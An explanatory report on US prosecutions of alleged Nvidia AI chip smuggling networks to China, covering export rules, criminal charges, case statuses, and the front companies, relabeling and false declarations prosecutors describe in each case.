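# US criminal prosecutions of AI chip smuggling networks to China

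## The export rules, the criminal charges and where each case stands

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips developers use most to train and run AI models. The US company Nvidia designs the leading ones, and since October 2022 exporters have needed a license from the US Commerce Department to send its most powerful chips to China. Some Chinese buyers pay intermediaries to get the chips without a license. Since August 2025, the US Justice Department has brought criminal charges against several groups it accuses of supplying these buyers. The largest case concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion.

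The cases involve four Nvidia chip models. The A100 came out in 2020 and the H100 in 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and the B200 is from the next generation. Manufacturers usually mount up to eight of these chips on one circuit board called a baseboard and build the board into a server, so the goods in dispute are often boards or whole servers.

Most public knowledge of these networks comes from prosecutors, and how much weight it deserves depends on the type of document. A complaint is an agent's sworn accusation. An indictment is a formal charge by a grand jury, a panel of citizens that hears only the prosecutors' side. Both contain allegations, and the defendants are presumed innocent until a court convicts them. In a plea agreement, a defendant signs an admission of guilt, which binds only that defendant. Neither Nvidia nor Super Micro Computer, a California server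 maker that three of the defendants had ties to, is a defendant.

### The license rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, published its first rule on AI chips on October 7, 2022. The rule covered chips that could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more and reach a computing power score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. An H100 scores more than three times that. When the Justice Department announced the Super Micro charges, it described the regulations as a formal finding that the transfer of such computing power to China poses an unacceptable risk to national security.

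Nvidia got around the double threshold by selling Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its data link slowed to 400 gigabytes per second, and later a similar version of the H100. In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, kept the test of computing power, and added a test of computing power per unit of chip area. The same rule extended the license requirement to about forty more countries, and to buyers anywhere whose headquarters or parent company was in China. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not among the listed countries. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have required licenses for exports to most of the world, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May, before exporters had to comply.

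On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. The offer did not include the more powerful B200. The Washington Times (2025) reported the next day that the Commerce Department was still settling the details. Sellers continued to need a license, but in January 2026 BIS moved applications for chips of the H200's class from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The policy, including the 25% share, was still being negotiated with Chinese leader Xi Jinping in June 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026).

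In the latest change to the export rules, the Commerce Department announced on November 16, 2026, that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States (EconoTimes, *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*, 2026). Prosecutors had by then named Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand as stops on the way to China.

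### How a shipment to Malaysia becomes a crime

Before that announcement, a company in Los Angeles could send H100s to a genuine Malaysian buyer without a license, so long as the buyer had no Chinese parent. In the criminal cases, the final destination matters because the export regulations treat goods that pass through one country on their way to another as an export to the second. A crate addressed to Malaysia but meant for China therefore needed a license for China when it left the United States, though nothing on its papers would have shown this. In one Los Angeles case, EconoTimes reported, prosecutors said the shipments' paperwork appeared valid on departure because the stated destinations did not then require a license.

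Prosecutors have to prove where the exporter meant the goods to go and what the exporter knew. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) makes it a crime to break the export rules "willfully", so an accidental violation can bring a fine from BIS but not a prison sentence. In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about dealing in firearms without a license, the Supreme Court held that a person acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, even if they don't know which law forbids it. Federal courts have applied that reading to export and sanctions offenses. A chip exporter who knows that the chips are going to China and that sending them there is illegal therefore acts willfully, even without having read the BIS rule or knowing its thresholds. Lies about the destination help prove both, since someone who thinks a sale is legal has little reason to hide the customer.

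A case in Georgia has unusually direct evidence of this kind. In the Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, prosecutors accuse Stanley Yi Zheng of Hong Kong, Matthew Kelly of New York State and Tommy Shad English of Atlanta of trying to buy servers in California in the names of Thai companies. The first order, in October 2023, was for 750 servers at a total of about $170 million, and 600 of them contained a controlled chip. English allegedly signed a certificate stating that the servers were not destined for China. In March 2024 Kelly sent Zheng a draft message to possible partners that mentioned customers in China. Zheng replied about 28 minutes later with a message that began "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA" and explained that the US government might notice an embargo violation. If a jury accepts the messages as genuine, it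 will be hard to argue that Zheng thought the plan was lawful.

Neither that order nor a second one for 500 servers went through, because the seller and the chip's manufacturer asked questions about the buyer. The charge is conspiracy, which can apply to an agreement to break the law even if no export is completed. Agents arrested Zheng on March 22, 2026, two days after the court issued the complaints, and the other two surrendered on March 25. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the government had until June to decide on formal charges.

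An ECRA offense carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The same limits apply to attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can charge people who arranged a shipment without handling it. In Houston, a Commerce Department agent swore a complaint against Benlin Yuan, which the Justice Department (2025) released. It relies on the statute's conspiracy clause, the general ban on unlicensed exports and the section of the regulations containing the chip controls.

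Smuggling is a separate and older offense, with a maximum sentence of 10 years. Prosecutors must show that the defendant fraudulently or knowingly sent goods out of the country, or tried to, in violation of any US law or regulation. The statute also covers anyone who buys, hides or moves goods before export, knowing that they are meant to be exported illegally, so a warehouse worker can commit the offense without dealing with a customer in China. A general conspiracy statute, with a maximum sentence of five years, covers agreements to commit any federal crime or to defraud the government. Defrauding the government includes obstructing an agency's work by deceit, so this charge can fit defendants who allegedly lied to export inspectors.

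Each money laundering count carries up to 20 years in prison. The statute forbids hiding criminal profits, and it also forbids sending money into the United States from abroad to promote certain crimes, including smuggling, even if the money was legally obtained. The Tampa case fits this second type, since prosecutors allege that more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China funded the scheme.

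### The five main cases

The table gives the charges as prosecutors first announced them and the latest known step in each case, with its date.

| Case | Court and date of announcement | Defendants | Charges | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Los Angeles, August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | ECRA violation | A guilty plea of January 16, 2026, and a sentence of a year and a day of June 12, 2026, very probably belong to this case |
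| Janford Realtor | Tampa, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Curtis Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | ECRA conspiracy and violations, smuggling, money laundering conspiracy; for Ho and Raymond also money laundering | Agents arrested all four on November 19, 2025 |
| Operation Gatekeeper | Houston, December 2025 | Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global, Fanyue Gong, Benlin Yuan | Hsu and Hao Global: smuggling and unlawful export activities. Gong: conspiracy to smuggle. Yuan: ECRA conspiracy | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty; in June 2026 the judge postponed their trial |
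| Super Micro | Manhattan, March 2026 | Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun | ECRA conspiracy, smuggling conspiracy, conspiracy to defraud the United States | Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026. Liaw pleaded not guilty and is due in court on May 3, 2027. Chang is at large |
| Earthmade Computer | Los Angeles, October 2026 | Greg Lui | Three counts, including ECRA conspiracy | Agents arrested Lui on October 1, 2026 |

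**Los Angeles, ALX Solutions.** Agents arrested Yang in early August 2025, and Geng surrendered the same day. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* accuses them of exporting tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips through their company between October 2022 and July 2025 without ever applying for a license. A magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a detention hearing for Yang.

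On January 16, 2026, a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in federal court in Los Angeles to conspiracy over AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars" (Clough, 2026, *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China*). On June 12, a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national to a year and a day in prison for the same kind of conspiracy (Clough, 2026, *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme*). The second article cites the same US Attorney's office that had charged Geng and Yang. The place, the offense and the sum fit the ALX case, but they fit Geng and Yang equally well, so they do not establish which of them received the sentence.

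A sentence of a year and a day can end sooner than a sentence of exactly one year, because federal prisoners can earn time off for good conduct only on terms longer than one year. Either sentence is far below the 20-year maximum for the original charge.

**Tampa, Janford Realtor.** The indictment contains 18 counts against Ho, 12 against Raymond and four each against Li and Chen, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The maximum terms for Ho's counts add up to 330 years, so the gap between the statutory maximum and a likely sentence is even wider here. The government also wants to confiscate 50 H200s that it says the group meant to export. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes still described the Tampa scheme as an allegation.

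That survey counted 14 defendants in five prosecutions, which matches the table if Hao Global counts as a defendant. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one decision that excluded key evidence, but did not name the court or give the reason. Such a ruling can badly weaken a smuggling prosecution, because prosecutors often rely on seized phones and private messages to prove what a defendant knew.

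**Houston, Operation Gatekeeper.** Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, two months before prosecutors made the case public. According to court documents cited in the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others knowingly exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Covering Katy News reported that Hsu faced up to 10 years on the smuggling count and five on the export count, and agreed to cooperate in return for a possible sentence reduction. A five-year maximum is too low for an ECRA offense, so Hsu seems to have avoided the heaviest charge available. The court set sentencing for February 18, 2026. Judges often postpone a cooperating defendant's sentencing until after the other defendants' trial, which has been delayed in this case.

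Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty and chose a jury trial, according to The Wire China. The trial was due to begin on June 15, 2026. Earlier that month, Senior Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to hand over nonpublic White House communications about the policy on Nvidia's sales to China, after lawyers for one of the two men argued that the material might prove their client's innocence. Hoyt went further than the defense had asked, Bloomberg Tax reported, and treated the president and the Justice Department as a single prosecuting arm of the government. He had also indicated that refusing to produce the records would justify dismissing the case.

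Prosecutors replied that the communications were privileged. They also argued that nobody had licensed these exports at the time of the alleged scheme in 2025, regardless of what the president announced afterward. Liz Cannon, a former supervisor of export cases at the Justice Department, suggested that they might call a Commerce Department licensing officer to explain this to the jury. Late on June 15, Hoyt reversed the disclosure order in a paragraph at the end of an order delaying the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026). The reversal made dismissal over those records less likely, at least for the time being. Hoyt's chambers had not given a new trial date.

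**Manhattan, Super Micro.** A grand jury returned the indictment on March 17, 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Chang was general manager of its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Scannell reported for CNN that agents arrested Liaw in California, a court granted him bail, and Chang remained at large. Liaw pleaded not guilty on April 1, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026).

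Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The plea covered four counts: conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle and to defraud the United States, and an obstruction count that was not among the charges announced in March. The next day MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US* reported the plea from newly unsealed court documents. EconoTimes refers to a plea agreement of November 12, but that can at most be the date of a later document, since the other two outlets had reported the plea a month earlier. The agreement requires Sun to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask for it. Sun is in home detention in New York and is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027.

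Sun's guilty plea does not decide the case against Liaw, though Sun could now become a witness at Liaw's trial. The court moved that trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena that might matter to the defense, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). Five weeks later, EconoTimes reported that Liaw was due in court on May 3, 2027, but that date may refer to a hearing rather than the start of the trial. Super Micro has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

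**Los Angeles, Earthmade Computer.** In the newest case, the Justice Department accuses one defendant, Greg Lui, 38, of San Gabriel, California, of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with false paperwork and through third countries (*California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The alleged exports date from 2023 and 2024, according to CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026), well before the H200 announcement. Lui was arrested on October 1, 2026, and was due to enter a plea that afternoon.

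## Front companies and routes through Southeast Asia: the ALX, Janford and Earthmade cases

Prosecutors describe much the same plan in both Los Angeles cases and the Tampa case. A small US company buys controlled chips or servers from another US company. It names a customer in a country to which such goods could then be shipped without a license, and ships them to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, where someone sends them on to China. The payments usually come from China or Hong Kong. A guilty plea and a prison sentence very probably came from the ALX case, but the details of all three schemes come from prosecutors and investigators and have not been tested at trial.

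### What the seller, the shipper and customs could see

The plan can work because nobody along the route has all the information. The US seller receives an order from another US company. A domestic sale is not an export, so the seller needs no license and often has only the customer's word on where the goods will end up. Some sellers ask for the name of the end user, the organization that will run the equipment. They can then check whether that organization exists and has a plausible use for the equipment. Sellers can see who pays them, but normally not who pays their customer.

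The shipper is often a freight forwarder, a firm that arranges transport for others. It sees the crates, a description of the contents and the next address. For goods this valuable, the exporter must file an electronic declaration with the US government listing the recipient, the destination country, the type of goods and their value. Customs officers can open a crate and compare its contents with the declaration. If the two match and the destination is permitted, they have little reason to stop the shipment. At that point the goods have not yet moved on to China, and the declaration does not cover bank transfers.

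In each case, investigators later found something that did not fit the declared sale. The firms that supposedly received ALX's chips never paid for them. Janford was a real estate company buying AI hardware. In the Earthmade case, a participant allegedly told a Malaysian official that servers shipped to Kuala Lumpur had gone to a buyer in China. Prosecutors did not say in their announcements which facts started the investigations.

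### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions operated from El Monte, east of Los Angeles. According to the complaint, it was founded shortly after the first chip controls of October 2022, so it had no earlier trade in AI chips that might explain its later exports. The founding date alone is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since demand for the chips rose sharply in the same months and many honest dealers entered the market.

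The BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China* reports that court documents describe three known employees at ALX: Chuan Geng, who handled the finances; Shiwei Yang, the secretary; and a chief executive whom the documents did not name. Prosecutors allege that all three had full authority over decisions and coordinated the shipments, which matters most for Yang, whose job title suggests a minor role. ALX had no website, but a cloud computing business called ALX-Cloud described itself online as an ALX subsidiary. A cloud provider has an obvious use for H100s, but less obvious reasons to send them to freight forwarders in Southeast Asia.

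On a 2023 invoice for more than $28.4 million, ALX allegedly told Super Micro that it was ordering for a customer in Singapore. A US export control officer, a Commerce Department official posted abroad to check on shipments, could not verify that the chips had arrived there. The named company did not exist at the address ALX had given, and investigators concluded that ALX appeared to have shipped the goods to different end users. The missing customer is good evidence that the declaration was false, but it does not establish that these chips went to China. To show the destination, the government relies on payments and messages.

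Investigators also searched export records, business records and company websites and found a December 2024 shipment and at least 20 earlier ones to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia, according to the Justice Department. Forwarders move other people's goods, so a declaration that lists a forwarder as the recipient doesn't identify the real customer. A forwarder as the final destination is one of the warning signs, known as red flags, listed in the export regulations.

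US customs officers checked the December 2024 shipment. The BBC reported that it contained H100s and GeForce RTX 4090s. The RTX 4090 is a gaming graphics card, but it is powerful enough to fall under the controls as well. Prosecutors say ALX labeled the shipment falsely, although their announcement is unclear about what was on the label. Labeling the chips accurately would not in itself have created a license requirement for Malaysia or Singapore. If the label did misdescribe the chips, the sender most likely wanted to avoid questions about who would receive them.

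The payments are stronger evidence. The Justice Department alleges that ALX received no payments from the companies to which it had supposedly exported goods, but received many from companies in Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from a Chinese company in January 2024. Third parties sometimes pay for goods in legitimate trade, for example when one company in a group buys for another, but that explanation is hard to believe if none of the declared recipients paid for anything.

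Shortly before the arrests became public in August 2025, agents searched the ALX office and seized Geng's and Yang's phones. They allegedly found messages between the two about shipping controlled chips to China through Malaysia to evade US export law. The Justice Department summarized these messages without quoting them. If the summary is accurate, the messages, unlike the other evidence, connect the Malaysian route to China and indicate that the defendants knew the trade was illegal.

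An Nvidia spokesperson told the BBC that the case showed smuggling to be "a nonstarter", that even small exporters face thorough scrutiny, and that diverted products get no service, support or updates. If the allegations are true, ALX sent at least 20 shipments over about two years before the one in December 2024, which fits poorly with the first two claims. The loss of support makes smuggled hardware less valuable, but some buyers evidently accepted this. Super Micro said it was committed to following the export rules and would cooperate with the authorities, but declined to comment on the case.

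### Janford Realtor

The Tampa indictment contains the clearest public account of a complete scheme, including two exports that allegedly succeeded and two that failed. Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li owned and controlled Janford Realtor, LLC. Prosecutors call it a front company, meaning one that poses as the real buyer while acting for someone else. According to the Justice Department, Janford never took part in a real estate transaction. The alleged conspiracy ran from September 2023 to November 2025.

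Gerut (2025), in *Four accused in black-market scheme to smuggle hundreds of Nvidia GPUs*, reported from the indictment that Ho, Li and Jing Chen first looked for customers in China, then placed orders through Janford and a second US company that the indictment does not name. The group therefore had Chinese customers before anyone in Alabama sold a chip.

Brian Raymond allegedly supplied GPUs to Ho and others through an Alabama company. The indictment describes him as chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia GPUs, Gerut reported, and a second, unnamed US company also supplied the group. The chips went from the United States to Malaysia and Thailand and then to China. Two exports between October 2024 and January 2025 delivered 400 A100s, a model then four years old.

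The group then allegedly tried to send newer equipment. The third export was to be ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s, and the fourth was to be 50 separate H200s. Law enforcement stopped both. If each supercomputer held eight GPUs, the two failed exports contained 130 chips, with about as much computing power as the 400 A100s that got through.

The counts suggest that prosecutors do not hold every defendant responsible for every shipment. There were four exports, and Ho faces four counts of violating ECRA, the export control statute. Raymond faces two, and Li and Chen one each. All four also face the broader charge of conspiring to violate the statute.

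The group allegedly falsified shipping documents to give Malaysia and Thailand as the destination, according to the Tampa Free Press' *Fake Florida Realty Firm At Center Of $4 Million AI Chip Smuggling*. Such documents are hard to catch because the goods do go to Malaysia or Thailand before being sent on. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants created fake contracts, which would have made the declared sales look genuine to anyone who asked for proof.

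Axelbank reports in *Two Tampa men indicted for fencing advanced computer parts to China* that the recipients in Malaysia and Thailand were also front groups. Janford's own cover was poor. It claimed an address in a Tampa office building that Axelbank described as phony, and Greg Kehoe, the chief federal prosecutor for the district, asked why a Tampa realty company was sending GPUs to Malaysia and Thailand. In May 2025, after the two completed exports, Ho tried to rename the company "Janford AI Solutions Realty". Ho may have realized that the old name attracted attention, but the new one still included "Realty" and would have done little to help.

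The Justice Department alleges that the conspirators received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. Axelbank reported that the group made nearly $4 million, but the indictment treats the transfers as funding for the scheme, and much of the money presumably went to suppliers. As payment for the 400 A100s alone, it would come to a little under $10,000 per chip. It looks too small to have also covered the failed exports, because the ten supercomputers alone would have cost $2.8 million at the price of servers in the Earthmade case, about $280,000 each. The customers may have owed the rest on delivery, or paid in ways that the $3.89 million figure does not include.

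Ho is charged with nine individual counts of money laundering and Raymond with seven, so prosecutors evidently believe they can trace the money to Raymond, the supplier. Selling GPUs to a company in Florida is legal, and a distributor who believed that Janford would use or resell them lawfully would not have committed a crime. The case against Raymond therefore depends on what Raymond knew about the customers in China.

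### Earthmade Computer

The Earthmade scheme was far larger, and its front company looked much more like a normal computer business. Greg Lui owned the company, Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry, another suburb east of Los Angeles. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reported that its website listed a range of servers and that it also appeared to resell several Nvidia products. Looking up Janford Realtor should have led a seller to refuse the sale, but a seller who looked up Earthmade would have found a computer company.

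Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used Earthmade in 2023 and 2024 to buy export-controlled servers and send them abroad with false documents naming permitted end users and destinations. The servers went to countries such as Malaysia and Singapore and then to China, according to *US alleges California man smuggled export-controlled servers to China* (Singh, 2026). They contained controlled Nvidia components, according to Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China*. The Justice Department has not identified the servers' manufacturer. Kovar noted that most of the servers on Earthmade's website were based on Super Micro hardware, but that does not establish where the servers in the indictment came from.

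According to the indictment, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur, Kovar reported. The indictment also states that an alleged co-conspirator later told an official in Malaysia that the servers had gone on to a customer in China. That statement is unusually direct evidence of diversion, but prosecutors may have trouble using it against Lui. US courts generally admit a co-conspirator's out-of-court statement against a defendant only if it was meant to further the conspiracy, and a confession to an official may not qualify. The co-conspirator could still testify in person.

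At the price in that transaction, $300 million would buy more than 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs each, they would hold over 8,000 chips, about twenty times as many as Janford allegedly got to China. This estimate is rough because the other servers may have had different prices and contents.

Earthmade was paid by a different route from ALX and Janford. Between January and October 2024, it received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, Kovar reported, citing the indictment. A bank looking for transfers from China would have missed these payments, which came from the country where at least some of the servers were supposed to go. But shipping companies rarely spend $176 million on servers. If they were passing on money from the real buyers, the payments concealed the customer just as the shipping addresses did.

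The real buyer's identity remains uncertain. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026), Roman Rozhavsky, head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, said that Lui had allegedly sold the Chinese government technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Rozhavsky did not name an agency or explain whether "government" included state-owned companies. Kovar's account of the indictment mentions only a China-based buyer, and Singh's account of the charges does not identify the customers. Prosecutors would not need to prove a sale to the government, since the charges are conspiracy to violate the export rules, smuggling and conspiracy to launder money. For now, the claim is best treated as an FBI official's statement rather than part of the charges.

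The same announcement uses the term "Super Intelligence (SI)" where the department's earlier releases on chip smuggling used "artificial intelligence". The new term does not indicate a different kind of chip.

### Which checks might have caught them

| Case | Supplier | Alleged scale | Source of known payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | Super Micro, in one 2023 purchase | Tens of millions of dollars, in at least 21 shipments | Companies in Hong Kong and China |
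| Janford Realtor | Raymond's Alabama distributor and another US company | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Wire transfers from China |
| Earthmade Computer | Not publicly identified | More than $300 million of servers | Two shipping companies in Malaysia |

Super Micro had the name of the supposed customer in Singapore and might have exposed ALX by visiting the address and finding no such company there. A visit would have cost very little compared with the $28.4 million sale. Super Micro may have made inquiries that a forged document or an accomplice satisfied, but it has refused to discuss the case.

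The same check would not have worked against Janford if the allegations about Raymond are true, because the person responsible for vetting the customer was part of the conspiracy. The companies that supplied Raymond had the next chance to catch the scheme. A manufacturer can require its distributors to report who buys restricted chips, and a real estate firm on that list should have prompted a call, since a product that does not fit the buyer's line of business is a red flag under the regulations.

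Earthmade would have been harder to catch by checking the buyer, since resellers routinely order equipment for other people. The seller would have had to ask about the end users' data centers. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 1,000 such servers need roughly 10 megawatts before cooling. A company with that much capacity in Malaysia or Singapore can easily prove it with a lease or an electricity contract. A shipping company acting for someone in China would have to forge the evidence or find a real data center operator willing to lie. But Earthmade may have split its purchases among several sellers, so that none of them saw the full quantity.

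Questions like these appear to have stopped the two orders in the Georgia case. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the defendants in that case planned to send servers through Thailand, as the Tampa group did.

According to EconoTimes, the license requirement that the Commerce Department announced in November 2026 covers all three transit countries in these cases. It lets the department examine the named buyer before the goods leave, instead of sending an officer to look for the goods afterward. But the rule exempts buyers headquartered in the United States, and ALX, Janford and Earthmade were all US companies. A future front company might try to use that exemption by claiming that the servers were for its own data center in Malaysia.

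## False labels and staged inspections: the Houston and Super Micro cases

The alleged front companies in Los Angeles and Tampa mostly needed a plausible customer and a permitted country to put on the shipping papers. The groups in the Houston and Manhattan cases faced closer scrutiny. Sellers' compliance staff asked who would use the equipment, and in Southeast Asia an audit team and a Commerce Department officer went to see the servers. Prosecutors allege that the two groups responded with invented customers, false product labels and fake servers.

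### The orders from Lenovo

Hsu, a businessman from the Houston suburbs, bought the chips through Hao Global from Lenovo, a computer maker with headquarters in Beijing and North Carolina. Lenovo is not a defendant. In the plea agreement, Hsu admitted agreeing to buy more than 7,000 H100s and H200s for about $160 million, The Wire China reported. Two Chinese companies supplied the money through intermediaries in several Asian countries. The two orders that The Wire China describes account for $66.4 million of the $160 million.

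In the first transaction, in October 2024, Hao Global bought 60 H100 baseboards for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance team that the end user was in the United States, so as far as Lenovo knew, the sale didn't need an export license. The real buyer was in Shenzhen. In November, a logistics company collected the boards from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina, took them to New York, and flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong.

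Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, was the buyer in the second order. It sent Hao Global $1.5 million on January 15, 2025, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards costing $55.6 million. This time Hsu named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. The first 32 boards were ready in February, but BIS agents detained them when Hsu tried to export them through Atlanta. The shipping information was "incorrect and misclassified", according to court documents quoted in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*.

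Hao Global nevertheless arranged to collect more GPUs from Lenovo on March 14. It is unclear whether Lenovo knew about the Atlanta detention by then. Investigators sometimes let a suspicious trade continue so they can follow the goods, and they may have had reason not to warn Lenovo.

### New labels in New Jersey

The March shipment went to a logistics company's warehouse in New York, and later goods went to one the company leased in Secaucus, New Jersey. The company worked for a Chinese logistics firm, whose orders listed the pallets' number, weight and size but not their contents. Whenever goods arrived, the Chinese firm sent "engineers" to test and inspect them. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), sworn by a Commerce Department agent in the case against Fanyue Gong, alleges that their real task was to hide Nvidia's name.

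Gong, whose Brooklyn company provided IT services to businesses such as internet cafes, allegedly hired these workers and directed them through a group chat whose name translates as "stick labels in warehouses". On April 29, 2025, Gong announced a job of 60 units, apparently baseboards. Another member asked for measurements so that one label would cover the barcode and another the Nvidia trademark. That evening someone reported that all 60 were done. The new labels carried the brand name SANDKYAN, and agents found no sign that a company by that name existed. A message about one set of labels gave the origin as China, but boxes that agents saw five days later said Taiwan.

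The labels matched false export declarations. From March 12 to at least May 13, a New York shipping company declared shipments of "adapter" products to an air freight facility near Toronto's airport. It stated that the products needed no license and left blank the classification code, which identifies the export controls that apply to a product. Since GPUs could go to a genuine Canadian buyer without a license, the false description, like the alleged one in the ALX case, would have mainly helped avoid questions.

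Agents also found a March shipping document for 23 pieces of "Sandkyan Adapter Group" that named the Hong Kong logistics company as the final recipient. Because the description matched the false labels, O'Neill concludes that these were Nvidia GPUs. That is a reasonable inference, but inspecting the contents would have provided stronger evidence.

One of the workers told agents about four or five jobs relabeling goods for Gong. The worker first spoke to agents after being arrested for entering the country illegally, and so had a reason to please them, but the chat messages support much of the account. It is harder to tell what Gong knew about the destination. The worker said that Gong never explained the purpose of the labels, and the messages from Gong that O'Neill quotes concern times, addresses and quantities. But Gong belonged to a second chat whose title named the Hong Kong company and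 a "New York Equipment Label Changing Service". A jury might also find it hard to think of an honest reason for covering the brand name on such expensive equipment.

### The undercover operation

On May 10, 2025, a representative of the company that leased the New Jersey warehouse told agents that 14 pallets were there and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, a Mandarin-speaking undercover agent spent about an hour in the warehouse and asked a worker why the labels needed changing. The worker said it was for "export purposes" and would not discuss it further. Agents removed the goods on May 13. At least some of them seem to have come from suppliers other than Hsu, since the few papers in the warehouse pointed to a Massachusetts retailer and an Australian buyer.

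The people waiting for the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. On May 20, a man whom The Wire China links to Fortune Global began negotiating with the agent over an encrypted messaging app. He offered $1 million for the chips, about 3% of their value, and agreed to pay it into a Houston bank account that the government had secretly set up. He also asked for a fictitious invoice to justify the payment and insisted that someone inspect the chips first.

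Benlin Yuan's alleged role began more than a week after agents had taken the chips. Yuan ran a Virginia IT company owned by a Beijing data center firm. According to *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), people at the parent company brought Yuan into a group chat about recovering the equipment, and Yuan supplied the names of six inspectors, at least four of them employees of the Virginia company. A member of the chat asked Yuan to make sure the inspectors did not reveal where the goods were going or mention the Chinese side, and Yuan replied, "Alright."

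Undercover agents watched on May 27 as the inspectors opened every box and checked the contents against an inventory that included 91 H200 baseboards. The inspectors had photographs of the boards with SANDKYAN labels, so the false name did not confuse them. The buyers' side then wired the $1 million. The undercover agent told them it was too late in the day to load the cargo. When three trucks came the next morning, BIS agents stopped the pickup. A member of the group wrote, "dissolve this group chat. Delete everyone."

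Yuan's later messages are ambiguous. In early June, a senior employee of the parent company circulated a list of problems with a proposed story for BIS that named the Virginia company as the customer. One problem was that the supposed seller, registered in Colorado, was a shell company that would not survive close scrutiny. The suggested remedies included building it a simple website. Yuan responded in a voice message that changing the customer would be "quite obvious" because the dates on some documents did not fit. Fox treats this message as part of planning a deception. Yuan's lawyers could present it as an objection to the deception, and could point to an earlier message in which Yuan wanted a reply "based on the facts".

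A separate batch of 85 A100s makes it harder to argue that Yuan only helped a business partner recover lost property. Yuan allegedly offered to store the chips at the Virginia office. An employee there, who was secretly cooperating with agents, was told to replace the Nvidia labels. A colleague wrote that Yuan was worried about problems, which the employee took to mean that the old labels could come off but the false ones should not go on. Agents followed the chips to a New Jersey warehouse and found them labeled as "contactor controllers". The packing slip named a company in Germany. After the agents' visit, the destination changed to Taiwan, and BIS detained the shipment. The evidence about Yuan's instructions is secondhand, so much may depend on whether the colleague's messages are admissible at trial.

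### What Lenovo could have checked

Lenovo told The Wire China that this was "a standard U.S. domestic sale" to a customer that had falsified its identity, paperwork and compliance assurances. It described its compliance program as rigorous and said it had cooperated fully with the authorities. Hsu's plea supports the claim that Hsu deceived Lenovo, but it does not establish how difficult the deception was to detect.

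Covering Katy News reported that Hao Global was inactive from 2014 until October 2024, the month of the first order. Its business addresses were vacant office suites, according to Click2Houston (2025), and KEDT (2025) reported that the chief federal prosecutor in Houston called the company a shell with virtually no assets. As with ALX, visiting the address would probably have raised doubts, and so would checking the company's history. Lenovo's description fits the first order better than the second. Once Hsu named a Thai end user, Lenovo had reason to expect the boards to leave the country, and it could have contacted the Thai company directly.

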